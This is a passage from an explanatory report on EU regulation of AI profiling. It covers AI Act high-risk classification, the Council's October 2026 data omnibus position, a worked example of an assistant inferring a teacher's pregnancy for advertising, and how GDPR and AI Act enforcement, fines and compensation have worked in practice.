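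| All materials exclude the evaluation of applicants, and no example suggests it | Not high-risk on this ground |

In the last case, an employer who still uses the assistant to rank applicants may take over the provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act. The same could happen to the garage if it advertised a vacancy with a tool whose provider had excluded that use.

Helping someone write their own CV is not recruitment under Annex III, because the assistant does not select or evaluate candidates for an employer. A provider can therefore exclude high-risk recruitment uses and still let the assistant help job seekers.

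Under the Commission's approach, a provider that forgets to exclude one item on the Annex III list could have to meet the full high-risk requirements for the whole product, because most assistants can rank applicants, assess a borrower or draft a message to persuade a voter. Providers will probably respond with long lists of forbidden uses, which protect people only if the provider also enforces them, for instance by making the assistant decline to rank applicants. A court could still adopt the narrower reading of Article 3(12), under which a general claim that a product is useful does not specify a use.

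Memory makes it harder for a provider to avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules once an assistant has a listed purpose. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that perform only minor tasks, but never if they profile people. For example, a recruiter might use an assistant only to convert applications into a standard format, which is a narrow procedural task. If the assistant also remembers that the recruiter is impatient on Fridays and prefers short answers, it profiles the recruiter. On a literal reading, the exemption then no longer applies, even though the profile has nothing to do with the applicants. The Commission's example of software that evaluates recruiters as well as their decisions supports this reading. A provider could avoid the problem by switching off memory in products it sells to employers.

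Outside such uses, the high-risk rules do not apply to an assistant that remembers its users and shows them advertisements for ordinary goods. The GDPR governs how long the assistant may keep information about them and for what purposes, and the EU is now considering changes to that law.

### What the data omnibus would change

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the data omnibus on 21 October 2026, eleven months after the Commission's proposal (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). An attempt to agree one two weeks earlier had failed, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The Council's position differs from the Commission's proposal on several points that matter for profiling.

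| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | New Article 88c names them as a possible legal basis for developing and operating AI | Similar rule, now Article 88bis |
| Sensitive data in AI | New exception from the ban in Article 9 | Exception kept, with more safeguards |
| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for a company merely because someone else could identify the person | Definition unchanged; new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
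| Solely automated decisions | Article 22 reworded so that a contract can justify them even if staff could decide instead | Change dropped from the first draft |
| Cookies | Rules move into the GDPR; websites must obey signals from the browser | Rules stay in the ePrivacy Directive; no browser signals |

Under Article 25a, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that third party passed the data to someone who can, the transfer would count as processing personal data. A processor working for the controller would always remain under the GDPR. This approach resembles the Court of Justice's judgment on the Single Resolution Board, so it would change less than the Commission's version. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European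 Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the Commission's version would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Neither version would help the maker of an assistant much, because the maker keeps each memory under a user's account and knows whose it is.

The change to Article 22 would have helped lenders most, because it would have settled that an automated decision can be "necessary" even when the company had another way to decide. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of this change early in the year. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists no change to Article 22 in its summary of the October position.

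The Commission wanted people to set their cookie choice once in the browser, and would have given the large browser makers four years to provide the signal. The Council rejected this. Under its position, websites still need consent for most cookies, but Cornelißen counts six exceptions, including a site's own anonymous audience statistics and the measurement of advertisements that depend only on the page. The advertising exception does not apply if the company profiles visitors or uses data from other sites. Visitors must be able to refuse with one click, and a site must then wait four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany wanted three.

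The Lyon shop would therefore still need consent for the cookie that recognises its visitor. The cookie rules matter less for an assistant because its users give it the most revealing data themselves.

### The dispute over legitimate interests

In April 2026 member states opposed the new article on AI outright, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but in October they accepted a version of it. The privacy organisation noyb calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the text makes almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful without consent, including data that people entered decades ago and data about people who have never used the company's products.

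The disagreement is about how much of the three-part test for legitimate interests the new article would settle. noyb reads the article as deciding the whole test in the company's favour. According to Cornelißen, the company's interests would still have to be balanced against people's rights, because the article refers to the existing rule in Article 6(1)(f). Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* took the same view of the Commission's version. It concluded that the article would only help a company to establish that its interest is legitimate, and that the company would still have to prove in each case that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest.

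If Cornelißen and Osborne Clarke are right, the article would not have changed the outcome for Meta's advertising in 2023, because Meta lost on the balance of interests. But noyb has a point about the article's reach, since it covers the operation of AI systems as well as their development, and nearly all commercial profiling software is an AI system. A company could argue that the legislators wanted courts to give more weight to its interests whenever software learns from data, whether the company is training a language model or predicting which shoes a user will click on.

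The two sides also disagree about safeguards. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object. The Council refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, which lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds, unless the objection is to direct marketing. noyb thinks this reference adds nothing because Article 21 applies anyway. Cornelißen reads it as extending the right to object to every use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis, which would be new for data that a company uses under a contract. Even a strong right to object has limited value for training because, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes, there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a trained model.

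Supporters of the reform think the current rules cost too much and give too little certainty. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, industry associations described EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity as overlapping and often contradictory, and warned the Council against weakening the reform. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said the changes would lower compliance costs and boost innovation. The argument about certainty has some merit for AI training, because many companies already rely on legitimate interests there without knowing whether a court will agree. But a rule that requires balancing interests case by case would remove only part of that uncertainty.

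Some supporters of reform are also dissatisfied. In June, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was cutting the legal text and leaving more to the regulators, whose strict interpretations had, in his view, made the reform necessary.

noyb wrote that Germany had supported the Council's position, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, with Austria and Estonia. Germany's objections do not amount to a defence of privacy. It wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and an assessment of the effects beforehand.

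The European Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations can start. Rudl expects this in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo, and the political camps were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). A joint draft by the civil liberties and industry committees would largely preserve the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, MLex reported in June in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Ireland's presidency of the Council ends on 31 December, so Lithuania, which takes over next, will probably have to begin the talks. If the cookie rules survive, member states would have another 24 months to write them into national law.

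### A pregnancy that the user never mentioned

Suppose a teacher in Porto uses an AI assistant that remembers her conversations and shows her advertisements. Over two weeks she asks which cheeses can carry listeria, why coffee has begun to smell unpleasant, and whether she could still lead a school trip in seven months. She never writes that she is pregnant, but the assistant saves the note "probably pregnant". A month later she asks for help with a spreadsheet, and an advertisement for prams appears below the answer.

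The company has used her data in three ways and needs a legal basis for each.

| Use | Ordinary legal basis | Exception for health data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering her questions | Contract | Explicit consent |
| Saving the note | Contract, if she chose memory as a service of its own; otherwise consent | Explicit consent to the memory |
| Selecting the pram advertisement | Consent | Explicit consent to the advertising |

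Contractual necessity is a stronger justification for an assistant's memory than for Meta's advertising. An assistant can answer questions without memory, so memory is not indispensable to the basic service. But the Court of Justice assesses separate services individually, and a user who turns on a memory feature has asked the company to remember. This reasoning does not extend to advertising, which the user did not request.

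The note that the teacher is pregnant is health data even if it is wrong, for instance because she was asking on behalf of her sister. Her general acceptance of "personalised advertising" would not be enough to let the company use the note to show her advertisements for prams. The company would have to ask for her explicit consent to using health information for advertising, and let her keep using the assistant if she refused.

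Even with that consent, the advertisement would not be lawful everywhere. If Meta learned of the pregnancy from its assistant and showed the prams on Instagram, the Digital Services Act's ban on advertising based on sensitive data would apply. The ban probably would not apply to an advertisement inside the chat, because an assistant that only answers its user does not spread users' content to the public and so is probably not an online platform. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close this gap.

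She can object to the use of her data for direct marketing at any time, without giving a reason, and the company must then stop, including any profiling for that purpose. She can also withdraw her consent. But if the company removes the pram advertisements and keeps the note, the assistant may still suggest recipes for expectant mothers. If it deletes the note but keeps the conversations, the software may draw the same conclusion again. To erase the inference properly, the company has to delete it and prevent the software from drawing it again from the old messages.

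Later advertisements can do more harm than the first. If she loses the pregnancy and does not tell the assistant, it will keep showing her advertisements for prams. Her partner or pupils might also see one on a shared screen before she has told anyone. The GDPR requires companies to keep data accurate and up to date, and to store them no longer than necessary. A note about a pregnancy should therefore expire unless the user confirms it, but a note that she prefers short answers can last for years.

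The company's privacy notice must cover the memory as well as the conversations. If she asks for her data, the company must include the note in its answer. A settings page that shows only the facts she stated herself would be incomplete.

The AI Act adds little protection for a pregnant user whose assistant remembers her pregnancy and shows her an advertisement for prams. The notice that she is talking to a machine need not mention what the assistant remembers or why she sees the advertisement. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not list pregnancy, and an advertisement for prams is unlikely to cause significant harm. Selling prams is also not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

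The result changes if the company uses the same note for another purpose. If the assistant also carried job advertisements and showed fewer of them to women it classified as pregnant, it would probably be high-risk from December 2027, and the company would have to check for this kind of bias. Refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is already direct sex discrimination under EU equality law. The system would also be high-risk if a health insurer used it to set a woman's premium.

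The data omnibus would probably not make the pram advertisement lawful without her consent. Article 88bis concerns only the ordinary legal basis and leaves Article 9 in place. The new exception for sensitive data would cover data that end up in training material incidentally. The company must delete such data when it finds them or, if that is impossible, keep them out of the model's output. The exception would therefore probably not cover a memory that records a pregnancy in order to use it later. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a Council draft of May 2026 also excluded data collected through prompts from the exception for developing AI. If the final law keeps that limit, the company could not use the exception to train a model on the questions she typed.

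## Who enforces the two laws, and what the fines have achieved

The teacher in Porto who sees prams advertised below her spreadsheet can complain under both laws, but the GDPR gives her stronger rights. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must look into her complaint and tell her the outcome, and she can go to court if it does nothing. Under the AI Act, the authority only has to take her complaint into account when it supervises the market, and it doesn't have to give her a decision.

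### How a GDPR complaint travels

The teacher would complain to the Portuguese data protection authority. If the company has its main EU establishment in Dublin, the Irish authority leads the case, which then goes through these steps:

1. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to object.
3. If the Irish authority rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the disputed points in a binding decision.
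4. The Irish authority adopts the final decision, which the company can challenge in the Irish courts.

The system spares companies 27 parallel investigations, but it puts most large technology companies under the regulator of one small country. Step 3 limits that regulator's influence, as Meta's case showed. Companies without an EU establishment, such as the makers of Replika and Character.AI, have no lead authority.

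An urgent procedure is much faster. It turned Norway's ban on Meta's behavioural advertising into a ban across the European Economic Area within about four months, on the EDPB's orders. Meta argued in court that the EDPB had gone too far. General Court of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), a press release of 9 December, announced that Meta had lost. The judges held that the EDPB may order a final ban that applies everywhere, as well as prolong a national measure. They also found that Meta had not shown that less intrusive means would fail to achieve its aims. Other national authorities that lose patience with a lead authority can now rely on this judgment, although the procedure remains reserved for exceptional circumstances.

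Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 will set deadlines for ordinary cross-border cases from April 2027. The lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases.

### Who supervises which AI system

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities check AI systems much as similar authorities check toys and electrical goods. The AI Office in the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The omnibus also put it in charge of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Specialised bodies supervise some other systems.

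| System | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The Lyon shop's recommendations | French data protection authority | French market surveillance authority |
| A bank's credit scoring | Data protection authority where the bank has its main establishment | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| A party's own software for persuading voters | The party's national data protection authority | Data protection authority, or a body with similar independence |
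| TikTok's feed, Facebook's job advertisements | Irish authority | AI Office |
| ChatGPT | Irish authority | AI Office |

The Commission therefore supervises TikTok's feed under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

### Authorities on paper

Member states had to name their authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. According to a list kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 17 June 2026. Twelve had partly done so or published a draft law, and six had named neither. Notifying authorities approve the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight states on the Commission's list of contact points in March.

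Austria was one of the six. If the nurse in Linz had wanted to report the lender in June for banned social scoring based on his browsing hours, he would have had no Austrian market surveillance authority to report it to. He could have complained about the use of the same data under the GDPR to Austria's data protection authority.

Some of the nine may not be ready either. The Institute counts Denmark because a Danish law named the Agency for Digital Government in 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark still had no national supervisor or complaint route for the rules that had just begun to apply. The 2025 law may have covered only the earlier rules.

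The AI Office is small. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their sale and impose fines, but these powers do not concern profiling. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By November the Office was still at the first stage, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents. An open letter urges the EU to follow up these requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

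No authority appears to have penalised anyone under Article 5 of the AI Act by early December 2026, 22 months after its bans began to apply. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* reports that national representatives discussed their experience with prohibited practices on 18 November, but mentions no penalty. Some companies may have dropped banned practices before anyone investigated, though the record cannot show how many. The more obvious explanation for the lack of penalties is that, for much of this period, many countries had no authority that could open a case.

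### Two authorities and one set of facts

If the lender in Linz uses browsing hours unlawfully, a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority could both act against it. They could disagree about the facts or the law, and could punish the lender twice.

The Court of Justice addressed the risk of regulators disagreeing in Meta's German case, C-252/21. A competition authority that doubts whether a practice complies with the GDPR must consult the data protection authorities. They must answer within a reasonable time, and if they do not, the competition authority may continue alone. The Court derived these rules from the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties. That duty binds every national authority, so the same rules very probably apply to market surveillance authorities too.

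The leading case on double punishment is *bpost*, C-117/20, about the Belgian postal company. The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in 2011 over its rebate system, and a court later annulled that fine. In 2012 the competition authority fined it €37.4 million over the same system. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that whether the offence is the same depends on the facts, not on which law the authorities enforce or which interest they protect.

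The Court nevertheless allowed a second procedure if clear rules make the duplication foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties do not exceed what the seriousness of the breach justifies. Article 99(7) of the AI Act meets part of this test by requiring an authority that sets a fine to consider any fines other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct under other laws.

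In the lender's case, a data protection authority might fine it €2 million for using the browsing data without a legal basis, and a market surveillance authority might then calculate a €3 million fine for social scoring. The second authority would have to explain why the full €5 million is proportionate, or reduce its own fine. If the second authority opened its case four years after the first had finished, the lender would have a good argument against any second fine. The two cases may also rest on different facts, because unlawfully collecting data from news sites is a different act from refusing a loan because of a score.

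Some countries could avoid part of the problem by having one body enforce both laws. Luxembourg's draft law would make its data protection authority the main market surveillance authority under the AI Act, and the Dutch draft would give the data protection authority a coordinating role. France plans to put its consumer protection authority in charge instead.

### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. The date has slipped repeatedly. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor expected them early the next year (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026 a Commission official promised a draft "in the coming months" and said it would not wait for the two omnibus laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). No draft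 appears to have come out by early December, so there is no official joint position on profiling.

Most of what is known about the guidelines comes from a conference in Dublin in June. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, named transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics. The guidelines may allow a company to write its DPIA and its FRIA as one document. Pažereckaitė added that a company that needs a FRIA most likely needs a DPIA as well, but not the other way round. Profiling was not listed as a separate topic, although it is relevant to all four.

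Companies get guidance from several bodies. The Commission published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments in November and is collecting comments until 15 January 2027. In its guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the European Data Protection Board says a data protection impact assessment is probably mandatory wherever a platform has identified a systemic risk. If TikTok reported "rabbit holes" to the Commission as a risk, that would be a reason to examine the same feed under the GDPR.

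### Years to a fine, and longer to a payment

The GDPR has an enforcement record of more than eight years. Regulators are slow to decide large contested cases, and the courts then add years.

| Company | Complaint | Fine | Last court ruling on the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2018 | July 2021 | Annulled, March 2026 |
| Criteo | November 2018 | June 2023 | Upheld, March 2026 |
| Grindr | January 2020 | December 2021 | Upheld, October 2025 |

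The complaints against Meta took four years and seven months to reach a fine, and the one against LinkedIn took more than six years. Both companies had the money to contest every point, so an ordinary complaint about an unanswered email probably ends much sooner.

According to noyb's calculation from the EDPB's figures, an average of 1.3 percent of cases before national authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. This figure makes the authorities look more passive than they are, because many complaints are trivial or mistaken, and a case can also end with an order, a reprimand or the company handing over the data. It also does not show how serious the cases without a fine were.

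Data protection authorities' workload is growing. DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the authority in Lower Saxony, one of Germany's 16 states, received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70 percent more than the year before. One reason is that chatbots write complaints for people who ask about possible breaches, sometimes with invented case numbers. This helps people who could not have written a legal letter themselves, but officials have to read every page.

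In January 2026, the law firm DLA Piper put total GDPR fines at about €7.1 billion, more than half of it imposed by Ireland. The same newsletter reports a new €403 million fine against Google over location data. According to Irish press reports from early 2026, the Irish authority had collected only about €20 million of the more than €4 billion it had imposed. Most of the gap exists because Irish law lets the authority collect a fine only after a court has confirmed it, and an appeal delays the confirmation. Unpaid fines are therefore mostly postponed rather than lost, though the Amazon case shows that a company can also win.

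### Amazon's €746 million

Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, so a complaint from France went to the Luxembourg regulator, the CNPD. The CNPD opened an investigation in 2019, according to the business magazine Paperjam. Amazon used customers' behaviour to choose advertisements and relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis. In summer 2021 the CNPD found that this basis was not valid and that Amazon had not given people enough information. It ordered the company to comply and fined it €746 million, a record at the time.

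A first court upheld the decision against Amazon on 18 March 2025. On 12 March 2026 the higher Administrative Court annulled the fine but agreed with nearly all of the regulator's findings on what the company had done.

Amazon's €746 million fine was annulled because the CNPD had not examined whether the company was at fault. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, that an authority may fine a company only if it broke the GDPR intentionally or negligently. Nobody had clearly stated this rule in 2021. The CNPD's president, Tine Larsen, told RTL Lëtzebuerg in August 2026 (*No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof*) that it was working with the other EU authorities on a new decision. The CNPD must establish whether Amazon was at fault and whether the measures and the fine are proportionate. Larsen could not say when the decision would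 be ready.

Negligence could be harder to prove than it sounds. Under the Court's test, a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the law, even if it did not know. Amazon can point out that Recital 47 of the GDPR describes direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, and that the Court did not reject Meta's reliance on this basis until July 2023. The regulator can answer that a recital about marketing in general never covered profiling on this scale, and that Amazon's duty to inform its customers was clear from the start.

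Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) presented the result as a victory for the company. CNPD (2026) stressed that its main measure had worked, because Amazon had complied with the order before the court hearing. Both descriptions are fair, since after nearly eight years Amazon had paid nothing but had changed how it used its customers' data.

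The ruling will affect other regulators. In September 2026 the EDPB published a five-step method for deciding on fines. In the third step, the regulator determines whether the breach was intentional or negligent. If it was, and the breach is not minor, the method sets a strong presumption in favour of a fine. Authorities that follow the method should not lose a case the way Luxembourg did, but older decisions that skipped this step remain vulnerable.

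### What individuals have won

People can also claim compensation in court, without waiting for a regulator. Since a ruling of May 2023 about the Austrian postal service, they need not show that their damage was serious, but they must show that they suffered some. The amounts for tracking and similar breaches vary widely:

| Court | What happened | Award |
|---|---|---|
| German Federal Court of Justice, November 2024 | Strangers copied Facebook users' data | Suggested about €100 for loss of control |
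| EU General Court, January 2025 | A Commission website sent a visitor's IP address to Meta in the United States | €400 |
| Leipzig Regional Court, July 2025 | Meta tracked a user on other websites and apps | €5,000 |
| Dresden Higher Regional Court, February 2026 | The same kind of tracking | €1,500 each in four cases |

For one person, €1,500 is hardly worth the trouble of suing Meta. But if a million users won that amount, Meta would owe €1.5 billion, nearly four times the Irish fine of January 2023. Most users have not sued so far, and courts in other countries may award much less for the same damage.

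Competitors may be more dangerous claimants. In November 2025 a commercial court in Madrid ordered Meta to pay €479 million to 87 Spanish media companies. The court found that Meta had gained an unfair advantage in the advertising market by profiling users for five years without a valid legal basis. Meta said it would appeal. The award was larger than the amount the Irish regulator had fined Meta for all of Europe, and the publishers' lawyers could rely on regulators' findings that the profiling was unlawful.

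### What changed on websites and in the market

Economists have mostly studied what happened when the GDPR began to apply, not the effect of fines. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg checked more than 27,000 popular websites before and after May 2018. The average number of outside technology companies on each site fell by 15 percent within about a week, but returned to its original level by the end of the year. The market for these services also became more concentrated, because sites that dropped companies tended to keep Google.

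Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from a company that serves travel websites to compare sites in the EU with similar ones elsewhere. The company saw 12.5 percent fewer cookies in the EU because some visitors now refused them. The remaining visitors were easier to follow over time, and advertisers came to pay more for each of them, which made up for part of the lost revenue. The people who opted out had probably already been deleting their cookies to avoid tracking, which made them look like new visitors in the data.

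Consent rates depend heavily on banner design. In an experiment with 40 people, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the size of the effect explains why regulators and companies fight over whether that button must appear there.

The best evidence on enforcement itself comes from France. The CNIL gave websites until the end of March 2021 to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, then sent formal orders and imposed fines. By its own count, the share of popular French sites that placed more than six third-party cookies fell from 24 to 12 percent between January 2021 and August 2022, and the share that placed none rose from 20 to 29 percent. There was no comparison group, and browsers were making such cookies less useful at the same time, so the figures do not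 show that enforcement caused the whole change.

In one case from the same campaign, a company's change is easier to attribute to enforcement. At the end of 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million because its users needed several clicks to refuse cookies but only one to accept them. The regulator gave the company three months to correct this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. In April 2022 Google announced a "Reject all" button, first in France and then across Europe.

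### Whether fines are only a cost of business

Critics say that large companies treat fines as an expense, and a simple calculation supports them. A platform that earns an extra €200 million a year by profiling people without valid consent gains €1 billion if the regulator takes five years to decide. If the platform thought it had an even chance of being caught, only a fine above €2 billion would have made the breach unprofitable on average. Amazon's €746 million fine was about 0.2 percent of its worldwide sales in 2020, and a company that appeals can delay paying for years.

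An order changes the calculation because it ends the €200 million a year, whatever the size of the fine. It can also outlast the fine, as it did in Amazon's case. But an order may not stop the profiling. Meta responded to its first one by changing its legal basis and continuing to profile people as before.

The orders that changed products fastest were precise and carried a further penalty for non-compliance. Google knew which button it had to add, by when, and how much it would pay for each day of delay. An order to "bring your processing into compliance" lets the company propose its own interpretation first, which the regulator may need another year or two to reject.
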